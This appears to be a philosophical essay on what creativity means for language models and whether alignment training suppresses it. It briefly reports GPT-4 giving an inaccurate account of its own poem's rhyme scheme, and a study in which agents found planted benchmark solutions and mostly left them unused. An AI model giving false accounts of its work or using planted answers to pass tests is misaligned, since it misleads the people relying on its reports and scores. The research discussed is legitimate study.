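# What Creativity Means for Generative Models, and How the Definition Affects Claims That Alignment Suppresses It

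## What creativity, alignment and suppression mean

In 2025, two groups of researchers compared large language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about creativity. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, concluded that popular ways of aligning a model (training it to follow instructions and to give answers people like) erode abilities it already had, including writing original poems. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that models trained on people's preferences produce more useful variety than the models they started from. The difference can't be explained by one group having chosen an unusual model, because both tested Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, and Tulu 3, a set of retrained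 versions of Llama 3.1 from the Allen Institute for AI, at the same two sizes.

West and Potts asked people which poems were the most original. Shypula and colleagues counted how many different outputs a model produced for one request, after throwing out or marking down the bad ones. Both are reasonable definitions of creativity, so both groups may be right, and the argument over whether alignment suppresses creativity may be partly about what the words mean.

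### Definitions of creativity

Psychologists usually define a thing as creative if it is original and effective, where "effective" may mean useful, fitting or worthwhile depending on the writer. Morris Stein gave an early version of this definition in 1953. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced its history in a 2012 article called "The Standard Definition of Creativity", and the definition now goes by that name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists widely accept it when they define creativity, though in experiments they often don't define it, and many philosophers reject part of the definition or want to add to it.

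Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that agreeing with the definition is easier than turning it into a score. Suppose a judge marks originality and effectiveness from 0 to 1. A string of random letters might get 1 for originality, since nobody has written it before, and 0 for effectiveness. Averaging the two marks gives the string 0.5, the same as a decent but unremarkable poem, while multiplying them gives it 0. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which also gives 0 if either mark is 0.

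The worry about random letters is old. In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant made originality the first property of artistic genius, but added that since genius "also can produce original nonsense", its products must also be models for other people to judge by. Most readers take this as an early statement of the standard definition.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds a third requirement, defining creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable". She also distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, so far as anyone knows. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is no less imaginative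 because Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden says we might hesitate to say so if an adult had been discussing the topic with the girl and had given her parts of the idea.

That qualification is hard to apply to language models. A model's training text almost certainly contains *Macbeth* many times over, along with commentaries on it, so whether an idea is "new to the model" depends on the training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Neither of the 2025 studies addresses this question or compares the model's output with the history of literature. West and Potts's judges compared the poems with each other, and Shypula and colleagues compared a model's answers with its other answers.

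Boden also distinguishes three ways of having a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules of an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, already allow. English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used this when he called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Friedrich Kekulé dropped the requirement that organic molecules be open strings of carbon atoms, which allowed benzene to be a ring, and a branch of chemistry followed.

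Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that weren't possible before, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is a tweak or something deeper. She is firmer that computers can trivially produce new combinations and that the hard part is getting them to discard the dull ones. On her definition, good selection is part of being creative. This is relevant to alignment because preference tuning largely trains a model in what to discard.

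Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reject the requirement that creative things be valuable. In one of their examples, a torturer invents a new variation on the rack that kills people too quickly, before they have suffered much. The device is morally bad and also bad as a method of torture, yet inventing it took some creativity. This is a problem for philosophers like Berys Gaut, who say that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Another example is William Herschel, who discovered Uranus and infrared radiation but also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun had inhabitants. Hills and Bird find it psychologically unrealistic that one talent produced his good ideas and another his bad ones, and they attribute both to a single powerful imagination.

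Hills and Bird also answer the argument from nonsense. If original nonsense isn't creative, then creativity requires more than originality, but the extra requirement need not be value. They suggest imagination instead. On their account, a creative person has many novel ideas, produces them by using the imagination, and is motivated to carry them through. They also doubt that Kant held the view people credit him with, because a few pages later he writes that taste must clip the wings of genius, which would hardly be necessary if everything genius produced were good.

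Defenders of the value requirement can reply that "creative" is a term of praise, like "progress", which people only use for changes for the better. The reply has some force, though "creative" doesn't seem to be praise in "creative accounting". The dispute affects which outputs count in experiments on language models. If value is part of the definition, researchers have to filter or weight outputs by quality before counting them; otherwise, failed outputs can count too. Even without a value requirement, Hills and Bird would not accept every novel output as creative. They would want to know whether imagination had produced it, and it is not obvious how to test a language model for that.

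### What the word applies to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people call persons, processes and products creative. Research on language models has in effect added a fourth category, the population of outputs, which is the whole range of answers a model gives to the same prompt.

A product is a single work, such as a poem, program or proof. Experimenters like products because judges can assess them without knowing where they came from. In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard argues that the creativity of processes is basic, and explains the creativity of products and people in terms of it. Two abstract paintings may match stroke for stroke, but if one painter copied the other, only the original is a creative work, because the two were made by different processes.

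Hills and Bird start from the agent instead, treating creativity as a trait that leads to creative acts and products. Brainard objects with the example of Ted, a teenager who does nothing but watch TikTok videos until one day he thinks of an original joke, films it carefully with props and sound effects, posts it, and goes back to watching. Ted has done one creative thing without being a creative person. On a stricter view, only something that acts on its own intentions can be creative (the agency condition). Anyone who holds this view will want to know what a language model intends before judging whether its poems are creative.

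Shypula and colleagues have populations of outputs in mind when they describe a user who asks a model for story premises. Ten coherent premises are not much help if they are all the same. This property is usually called diversity, meaning how much a model's outputs for one prompt differ from each other. It is easy to confuse with originality, which is how far a single output departs from what already exists or what people expect. If a model answers every request for a poem about rain with the same unprecedented poem, its output is original but has no diversity. Twenty different greeting-card verses would be fairly diverse without being original.

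In practice, the two are connected through selection. Someone who generates a hundred poems and keeps the best one, a selection budget of a hundred, has reason to care how much the poems vary, even if they want only one good poem. This matters much less to someone who reads only the first answer.

### From base model to aligned model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a different poem each time.

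Temperature is a dial on that draw. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Say that after "The coffee was" a model gives "hot" a probability of 70%, "cold" 20% and "late" 10%. Here is what happens to them:

| Temperature | hot | cold | late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

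As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "hot" every time. As it rises, unlikely words become more common whether or not they make sense, so the text becomes more varied and eventually turns to gibberish. Shypula and colleagues ran into both problems when they had models write programs. Their measure counts differences in meaning only among programs that run, so it gives lower scores when the temperature is too low or too high. Changing the temperature leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike training, which changes it in stages.

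The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, notes that this goal has little to do with being helpful, honest or safe. If you ask a base model for a poem about coffee, it may write one, or it may add five more requests for poems, because the prompt could plausibly be the first line of a worksheet.

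Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of prediction training on example requests paired with good answers. The model learns the format of an assistant's responses and picks up some of the style of whoever wrote the examples.

In the next stage, preference tuning, people or a model standing in for them compare answers to the same request, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, often using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each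 pair relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Song presents these algorithms as ways of pursuing a single objective. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training tries to make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

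Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, usually the model as it stood before preference tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The objective has an exact solution: the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

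$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two possible answers are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 0.5. The better answer ends up with 62% of the probability if $\beta$ is 1, and more than 99% if $\beta$ is 0.1. With no penalty, it gets all of the probability, even if people only slightly prefer it. If the two rewards are equal, the answers stay equally likely whatever $\beta$ is. So preference tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs. How much it narrows them depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the reward favours some good answers over others.

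Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. In West and Potts's study, for instance, aligned models strongly favoured 7 when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10; base models also favoured it, but much more weakly. Song says alignment objectives often cause mode collapse, and links it to a loss of both diversity and creativity. Only the loss of diversity follows from the definition, because mode collapse describes a set of outputs. Whether any one poem becomes less original depends on which outputs the model concentrates on, and those could in principle be strange.

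Researchers use "aligned" for nearly any model that has been through post-training, whether or not anybody was trying to make it safer. One of West and Potts's aligned models had received only supervised fine-tuning, while another had also received DPO and reinforcement learning. A reduction attributed to "alignment" may therefore come from training a model to imitate examples, training it to please raters, or both.

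### The alignment tax

People who expect alignment to have drawbacks often call them an alignment tax. Wiktionary's earliest example of the term is from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In the talk, published in 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment*, the tax is the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the most competent AI the user could otherwise have had. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page lists extra developer time and computing power as well as reduced performance. Claims about creativity concern only the reduced performance.

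Lost creativity may not be a tax in Christiano's sense, though, because his aligned AI is one that tries to do what you want. If you want a strange poem and the model keeps giving you a pleasant one, you could call that an alignment tax, or you could equally say the model is badly aligned with you. Which description fits probably depends on whether the developers could have trained the model to be just as helpful and safe without making it less creative.

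### Three readings of "suppresses"

The claim that alignment suppresses creativity has at least three readings. The strongest, lost ability, is that post-training has left the model unable to produce what the base model could, with any prompt or at any temperature. Such a loss is correctly called an "alignment tax" if the training was needed to make the model behave as intended.

Another possibility is that the model's default has changed, so it still has the ability but an ordinary request no longer brings it out. In a later paper that Brainard quotes, Hills and Bird write that depression can similarly stifle a person's creativity without removing it, much as a minor injury can mask a footballer's skill. Researchers can test whether a model still has an ability through elicitation, which means using prompting, sampling or light training to bring out what the model can do. One clear success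 is enough to establish that the ability survived. Failures are harder to interpret, because there is always another prompt to try. But if light training on a few hundred examples restores the ability, the model may have had it all along or may have learned it again.

There may also have been a trade, in which the outputs moved towards something else that people value, such as pleasantness, clarity or programs that run. A trade is compatible with either of the other readings, since a model might become pleasant by losing the ability to be strange or by not being strange unless someone asks. If there was a trade, "suppression" describes only one side of it.

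West and Potts's wording is consistent with all of these. They write that alignment recipes "erode" capabilities, which suggests loss, and that aligned models "tend towards narrow behaviors", which describes defaults. They also write that in poetry these models seem to give up originality for pleasantness, which is a trade.

Whether trading some originality for quality makes a model less creative depends on the definition of creativity. Suppose that after preference tuning, a model's stories are each a little less original but far more of them are worth reading. By originality alone, the model has become less creative. The standard definition also counts whether the stories are worth reading, so by that definition the model may well have become more creative, depending on how one weighs the two parts. For anyone who accepts the agency condition, tuning could not have suppressed the base model's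 creativity because it had none.

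## A painting made by accident: does creativity require an agent?

Suppose you knock over a set of paints while walking through a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. Berys Gaut, who described this case in 2010, wrote that "You would not be creative, since the painting was purely the product of luck." *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) rejects the conclusion Gaut drew about agency, but calls the case one of the strongest counterexamples to the standard definition. The picture is creative by that definition because it is original and people would enjoy looking at it, but nobody did anything creative.

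Gaut also writes that an oyster isn't creative when it makes a beautiful new pearl, nor is a tree when it grows an elegant canopy of leaves, nor the Earth's crust when its movements produce diamonds. Brainard quotes this passage with approval in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*. The clumsy visitor can act on intentions but didn't intend the spill, whereas the tree has no beliefs or desires and so, in Gaut's view, isn't acting at all. A language model isn't much like either of them, since it doesn't produce sonnets by accident and, unlike a tree, will write one about whatever you ask for.

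### The argument from agency

Examples like these have led some philosophers to accept the agency condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, of all the proposed conditions on how a creative thing must come about, this is the one that most philosophers have explicitly endorsed. They are still only a handful, and the psychologists it cites don't mention the condition at all. For generative models, the argument runs as follows:

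1. A work is creative only if something made it by acting on intentions.
2. Acting on intentions takes mental states, such as wanting a result and believing that a certain act will bring it about.
3. Generative models have no such mental states.
4. So a work that only a generative model made is not creative.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks a model can be creative has to reject one of the first three steps. The conclusion includes the word "only" because people also use models the way they use brushes, and then the intentions may be theirs. Some philosophers say this is always the case, and any creativity belongs to the people who wrote the software, chose the data or typed the prompt. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people can accurately envision what a large model will produce.

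### Whether a model can have intentions

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, treat this as the classic doubt about creative computers. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, replies that Lovelace's objection doesn't fit neural networks. For example, nobody gives a network rules for recognising goats. Its connections start at random values, and training adjusts them over thousands or millions of trials until the network identifies goats correctly, by a rule that may be impossible to put into words.

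That answers Lovelace well but is a weaker answer to Thomson-Jones (2026). *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that some traditional art is both rule-bound and creative, but argues that it is creative only because an agent is following the rules. On this view, a generative system's rules can only model certain functions of agency, which gives the appearance of an agent. The argument applies whether a programmer wrote the rules or the system learned them in training.

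Thomson-Jones is right that modelling a thing needn't produce it, since a computer model of a rainstorm produces no rain. But a program that models a chess player does play chess. The disagreement is over whether agency is like rain or like chess in this respect, and someone who already thinks agency is a matter of what a system does will think that modelling it can produce it, as with chess.

One way to look for a model's intentions is to ask about them. Langland-Hassan had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write a poem and then explain its choices. The model listed several, including an ABAB rhyme scheme that was supposed to give the poem unity and balance, but the poem rhymes AABB. Even a correct explanation would have been weak evidence that anything like a decision came before the words, since anyone can work out a rhyme scheme by reading the finished poem.

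In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell (2025) questions whether agency requires mental states. Helliwell argues that philosophers' reasons for requiring agency don't call for intentional action, and that a minimal, teleological (goal-directed) kind of agency would satisfy them. Agency is only meant to be one of several conditions for creativity, so a thermostat wouldn't count as creative just because it is arguably goal-directed.

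Helliwell's later paper, *Can AI Create with Flair?* (2026), examines the more detailed requirements that Gaut groups under the name "flair". A creative process must have a relevant purpose, some understanding or skill, some judgment in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the work. Gaut introduced each requirement to exclude a particular case. Purpose excludes the spilled paint, judgment excludes painting by numbers, and evaluation excludes chimpanzees whose paintings look good only because a trainer takes them away in time. Gaut thinks that computers lack the required understanding. Helliwell replies that skill is enough, because a great actor needn't be able to explain acting, and that some image generators have the relevant skill.

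Helliwell's example of evaluation is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while another scores how likely they are to have come from the training set. The standard is therefore resemblance to existing pictures, which is an odd aim for a creative artist. The scoring also normally happens during training, so when the finished generator makes a picture, nothing evaluates it to determine whether to stop.

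AI agents are a better example. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes how they work. A program gives a language model the user's request, a summary of what has happened so far and the latest result from outside. The model writes reasoning and then code, the program runs the code, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Such a system can produce a draft, test it, reject it and try something else. Franceschelli and Musolesi compare this to the cycle of generating and evaluating that psychologists find in human creative work.

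They still don't think this makes agents creative in every sense, and they distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on whether the output is observably new, valuable and surprising. Ontological creativity also depends on the process, the maker, and how the maker and the surrounding culture influence each other. They think agents have functionalist creativity, though not at its highest levels. Agents can combine ideas and explore existing styles, but in their view agents can't yet change the rules of a field, because agents choose each action by predicting likely text. They also admit that nobody has a good way to test for this.

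Franceschelli and Musolesi find that agents lack three things needed for ontological creativity: they don't take up tasks out of their own interest, they don't learn permanently from experience, and they have no intentions or personality. Requiring interest in the task for its own sake seems too strong. Gaut's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include the inventor Paul McCready, who developed a human-powered aircraft because he needed the prize money to pay off his debts. Permanent learning seems to help a person be creative over a lifetime, but each creative act doesn't seem to require it. That leaves the lack of intentions, where they point out that an agent can't refuse to generate a response. This is true even of a model that turns down a request, since the refusal is also a response. Franceschelli and Musolesi trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness.

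Someone who thinks that agency doesn't require consciousness won't be persuaded by this argument. The philosopher Tom McClelland, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, says that defenders of artificial creativity lose nothing by taking that position, and that the result is a "dialectical stalemate". I think that description is fair, and the stalemate is a reason to examine the argument's first step more closely, that creativity requires intentions.

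### Praise and ordinary language

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, defend that step with an argument from praise. When we call people creative, we praise them, and we don't praise people for things they aren't responsible for. So when we call something creative, we give somebody credit for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snowboarder who unknowingly leaves tracks that form a pleasing pattern when seen from high above. The pattern is new and pleasing, but the snowboarder deserves no credit for it.

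Paul and Stokes also appeal to the way people talk. "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, and "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" sounds like a misunderstanding of the word. Someone explaining why a Jackson Pollock painting is creative will probably mention how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, as well as how the result looks. Finally, they imagine a world whose inhabitants produce useful and beautiful things by pure instinct, as easily as we breathe, and conclude that it would contain no creativity. They say that none of these arguments is conclusive on its own.

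Not all praise gives credit. People who call a sunset beautiful praise it without holding anybody responsible. The argument from praise therefore works only if "creative" always gives credit, and somebody who is happy to call a tree creative will deny that. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the word expresses approval. When we apply it to a person, the approval usually becomes praise, but we can approve of what a model can do without thinking that the model deserves anything.

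Another reply to the appeal to ordinary language is that the language may have changed. Pearson and colleagues counted how often the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appeared in two large collections of text. In Google's collection of books, which they searched up to 2022, "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They also found a recent rise in News on the Web, a collection of online newspapers and magazines, where they searched texts from 2010 to 2022.

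They admit that this doesn't prove people consider AI creative. A writer may use the phrase "creative AI" to deny that there is any, or to report on the debate, and even writers who mean it may not have thought about it much. The word counts are weak evidence for other reasons too. People now write far more about AI of every kind, and neither count shows whether those who mention AI have become more likely to call it creative. "Creative AI" may also just mean AI for creative work, the way a brush is a creative tool.

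Pearson and colleagues have a better example in the philosophers who call AI creative while assuming that it has no intentions, because these philosophers haven't forgotten to check for an agent. But they are parties to the dispute, so Paul and Stokes can say that they are using the word wrongly. For evidence of how other people think, Pearson and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, in which people rated both the agency and the creativity of artificial systems well below those of humans, and the two ratings tended to go together. This result would be expected if creativity required agency, but also if people merely treated agency as a sign of creativity.

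Langland-Hassan cites songwriters as evidence that creative work often isn't intentional. Paul Simon has said that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. Neil Young sits down to write, quits as soon as he notices he is thinking, and starts again when an idea comes out of nowhere.

Young sits down to write a song and decides when to stop and when to go on, so he has intentions about the process even if the words arrive by themselves. Paul and Stokes require only that a work depend non-trivially on somebody's agency, and they mention that Pollock claimed to paint in a kind of trance. The songwriters are a problem for the stricter view that artists must have the finished work in mind beforehand, but Gaut doesn't hold that view either.

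### The tuned guitar

Langland-Hassan has a stronger argument, which is that a result can be neither intended nor accidental. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise. This is no accident, although the guitar intended nothing. Training tunes a neural network across millions of parameters, and in the same way Neil Young's genes and past experiences have tuned him to write the songs he writes. ("Tuning" here means everything that shaped the system, so a base model is tuned too, before any preference tuning.)

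If this is right, the spilled paint example shows only that pure luck isn't creativity. Intention can make a result more than luck, but training may do so too, in which case the first step of the argument from agency doesn't follow from the example.

The person who tuned the guitar has a stronger claim to credit for its harmony than the people who train a language model have for its poems, because the tuner knew which chord would come out and the trainers don't know which poems the model will write.

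Pearson and colleagues like the idea of tuning but think it isn't enough. They argue that a single good result could express a system's tuning and still be a fluke, or it could be the first of a long series of near copies. They wouldn't call a machine creative if it made one painting and then broke down.

The first half of this objection seems to confuse being creative with being known to be creative. A guitar is either in tune or not, even if one chord doesn't convince a listener. Langland-Hassan could say that the broken machine may well have been creative and that we'll never find out. The worry about near copies is harder to answer, because a well-tuned guitar does produce the same chord every time you strum it.

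### Creativity as a repeatable ability

Pearson and colleagues propose instead that creativity is an ability. A system has it if its internal organisation has produced at least one new and valuable thing and could, other things being equal, do so again in a way that is directed at a goal and not merely random. This definition excludes both a monkey that occasionally types a good poem and a machine that keeps producing the same poem.

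Since nobody can observe such an ability directly, we have to infer it, and they describe six kinds of evidence:

- The system has succeeded repeatedly.
- Its results are somewhat unpredictable without being random.
- It had an intention beforehand, for instance because it announced one.
- It can explain afterwards what it did and why.
- Somebody designed it to produce new and valuable things.
- It adapts when it meets an obstacle.

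None of these is necessary, and strong evidence of one kind can make up for a lack of another. Emily Brontë published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but we know she planned it carefully, and writing it took many smaller creative feats. We can therefore be confident that she could have written another good book. If a black box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative even if it could not describe its intentions.

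This explains why intentions seemed so important in the studio. If you had meant to make that picture, we could reasonably think you could make another. You didn't mean to, and we have no other evidence that you could, so we attribute the picture to luck.

Some of the evidence favors language models. They can write any number of poems that differ without being gibberish, and they can change course if you interrupt a story to say that it's dull. The evidence from explanation is weaker, as GPT-4's mistake about its own rhymes suggests. The evidence from design is mixed, because models are trained to predict text and please people, and neither is the same as being original.

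A drawback of the ability account is that it may imply that Gaut's tree is creative after all. The tree grows a distinctive canopy every year, through a nonrandom process that adapts to light and wind. Pearson and colleagues seem willing to accept this, since they consider it an advantage of their account that natural systems can be creative. They add that we feel less strongly that nature is creative than that people are, because we can see in much more detail how people produce their works. Anyone who found Gaut's verdict on the tree obvious will think this is reason enough to reject the account. It's also unclear how evolution fits the account. Pearson and colleagues want to allow that it is creative, but they describe it as blind and require an ability to be directed at a goal.

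### The consequence for alignment

West and Potts's result would still hold if creativity required an agent and no model were one. Post-training would then have had no creativity to suppress, but how original people find a poem doesn't depend on whether a model meant anything by it. If post-training makes a model's poems less original, a songwriter who uses the model for ideas is worse off and may reasonably complain of an alignment tax. Franceschelli and Musolesi could call this decline a loss of functionalist creativity. Thomson-Jones could agree that the decline happened, but would presumably want another name for it.

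In Helliwell's minimal sense, an agent only has to be directed at a goal. An aligned model arguably fits that description better than a base model, which may not carry out a request at all. Post-training might then make a model more of an agent while making its poems less original.

On the ability account, each kind of model has a fault. Suppose you ask each for a hundred poems about rain. The base model writes ten good poems, all different, and ninety pieces of worksheets and half-finished forum posts. It is erratic, although random typing would produce far fewer than ten good poems. The aligned model reliably writes competent poems, but nearly all of the ninety it produces are variations on the same one. Pearson and colleagues don't say how to weigh unreliability against repetition, so we can't use their account to decide which model is more creative.

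Whether post-training makes a model less creative also depends on whether creativity is only an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which creative people are also disposed to use their ability when the occasion arises. On this view, someone who could write wonderful poems but never did, despite having every chance, would not be creative. If post-training changed only what a model writes by default, the model could still write everything it could before, so it would keep the ability. But it would be less creative if creativity also requires a disposition to use that ability.

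## Two carpenters: does creativity require curiosity or independence from prompts?

Brainard accepts the agency condition but thinks generative models also lack something else, which she illustrates with two carpenters. The first picks an ornate dollhouse from a library guidebook and reproduces it by following the plan step by step. The second starts with a vague idea, gets better ones as she works, and ends up with a dollhouse she couldn't have described beforehand. Both carpenters meant to build a dollhouse and both dollhouses are beautiful, but Brainard says only the second carpenter was creative.

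### From not knowing to wanting to know

Brainard explains the difference with a rule from Gaut, the ignorance principle. If you make something creatively, you can't have known precisely both your goal and how to reach it before the creative process began. You may know one of the two. A mathematician trying to prove a stated theorem knows her goal exactly but not how to reach it, and a painter may know exactly how to drip paint without knowing what picture will result. The first carpenter knew both as soon as she had chosen her plan.

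In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard offers a reason why the principle holds. She thinks creativity is successful exploration, where exploring means trying to discover something without already having a plan for how to get there. Someone who explores successfully finds something out, so creativity always has epistemic value, the kind of value that knowledge and understanding have even when they are useless or harmful. A serial killer who invents new ways to stalk people and a detective who works out those methods to stop him may come to understand the same thing, even though the killer uses it to do harm.

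Brainard gives the same reply to Hills and Bird, who deny that creative things must be valuable. One of their examples is a "thought camera" that Nikola Tesla proposed in 1933. He believed that a thought produces an image on the retina, which a suitable device might photograph. Hills and Bird consider the idea creative but worthless. Brainard answers that Tesla came to understand what would be possible if his assumptions were true. If that small benefit is enough, the value requirement excludes very little, since almost anyone with a wild theory understands what would follow from it.

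A process can produce knowledge without being creative. A student who reads a chemistry textbook learns how bonds form but creates nothing. Brainard therefore holds that creativity requires agency as well as epistemic value. She argues that it would be surprising if this agency had nothing to do with the knowledge that creativity yields. A creative person must be pursuing that knowledge, at least in part, and we call the motivation to pursue knowledge curiosity.

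This is the weakest step in the argument, because people often learn things they weren't trying to learn. The carpenters don't settle the matter either, because they differ in motive as well as in whether they have a plan. When Brainard returns to them, the carpenter with the plan is working on commission and only wants a passable dollhouse, while the one without a plan wants to see what she can build. If a third carpenter improvised purely for the money and her dollhouse was as inventive as the second carpenter's, it would be odd to call her work uncreative because of her motive.

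Brainard could reply that even the third carpenter has to want to find out whether the roof will hold and how the rooms will look, or she would have no reason to try things. That's probably true, but then creativity requires only an interest in whatever is useful to know for the job. This is much less than the love of discovery Brainard has in mind when she quotes artists and scientists on their work, and it is much easier to imagine in a machine.

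### Why Brainard denied curiosity to the models of 2023

Brainard wrote in the summer of 2023, mainly about ChatGPT and GPT-4. She limits her conclusion to the models of that time and doesn't claim that machines can never be curious, so some of her reasons may not apply to newer models.

One limitation that Brainard cited is now out of date. Researchers at Microsoft had reported that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue", meaning that it couldn't work through intermediate steps before answering, as a person does on a scratchpad. It also didn't criticise its answers unless a user asked. Brainard used this mainly to question whether models had understanding and agency, since artists choose and reject ideas throughout their work. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents of the kind that Franceschelli and Musolesi describe test their own drafts and discard some.

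The change also helps with epistemic value. Brainard was willing to count a model's training as learning, but training ends before the model starts on a poem, whereas the second carpenter learns while she builds. An agent that runs its program and rewrites it after a crash is more like her.

Another of Brainard's reasons was weak from the start. When she gave ChatGPT a chance to show curiosity, it replied that it had no preferences of its own. Developers can train a chatbot to deny having desires or to claim them, so the reply is better evidence of its training than of what it wants.

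She also points out that a model doesn't pursue anything until someone tells it to. ChatGPT wrote her a sonnet about cheese when she asked, but it could not have decided to write one on its own. Agents weaken this point because a single instruction can now start a long series of actions that nobody specified, but they still need that first instruction.

Brainard's last reason is that, in her view, nothing a model learns matters to it. Its behaviour reflects the preferences of its programmers, the people who wrote its training text and those who rated its answers, but she thinks none of this matters to the model either. She also notes that many animals are curious, so curiosity doesn't seem to come from great intelligence. If she is right, models' progress since 2023 is no reason to think they have become curious, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence that they had.

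### Looking for curiosity in behaviour

Brainard cites one test that researchers can apply by observing behavior. The philosopher Lani Watson proposes that it is generally wrong to call people curious about a subject if they turn down information about it that they could get without giving anything up. Her example is a student who tells his professor that he is curious about something in the lecture but won't stay a few minutes to hear more, although he has nowhere else to be.

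Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, ran an experiment that fits this test well, although they weren't studying creativity. They put complete solutions where AI agents would come across them while working on computer tasks, then recorded how often the agents saw a solution and how often they opened or used it. The ranges below cover three models:

| Tasks | Saw the solution | Opened or used it |
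|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps) | over 90% | at most 6% |

In AppWorld, the documentation stated that one command "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw this sentence in 97.5% of its runs and used the command in 0.5%.

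An agent that ignores a solution it has found may not be incurious. It may have learned in training that using a ready-made answer is cheating, much as people who enjoy crosswords don't turn to the answers at the back. But inattention seems to explain some of the neglect. After seeing the solution to a Terminal-Bench task, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. Telling agents to investigate what they found also helped, though they still ignored the solutions in most runs.

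Engländer and colleagues also fine-tuned Cohere's Command A Reasoning in two ways, either on AppWorld's own narrow range of tasks or on a broader range of command-line tasks, and tested both versions on AppWorld. The narrowly trained version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44% against 35%) but was less likely to use the solution (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained version solved slightly more (69% against 66%). Narrow training seems to have made the model more like the first carpenter, who works well from a familiar plan and has no need to look up from it. But since both versions had been fine-tuned, the comparison can't show whether either was less curious than a base model.

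In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated environments, such as a household, with no task except to explore for up to 100 steps, and measured what share of the listed places, objects and other discoverable facts each agent found. Agents trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks often stopped early, covered only part of the environment or kept going back to the same few things. When the researchers alternated task training with training that rewarded discovery, agents explored more and also became better at the tasks. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly taught models to gather information on a variety of tasks, and found that the models carried the skill over to tasks they had never seen.

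Whether post-training produces an agent that explores therefore seems to depend on what the training rewards. Brainard might say that an agent rewarded for exploring is still only doing what its trainers want. But evolution presumably rewarded our ancestors for exploring, and we don't think that makes our own curiosity fake. Her objection has to be that exploring doesn't matter to the agent, which we can't test by measuring how much of a simulated house it explores.

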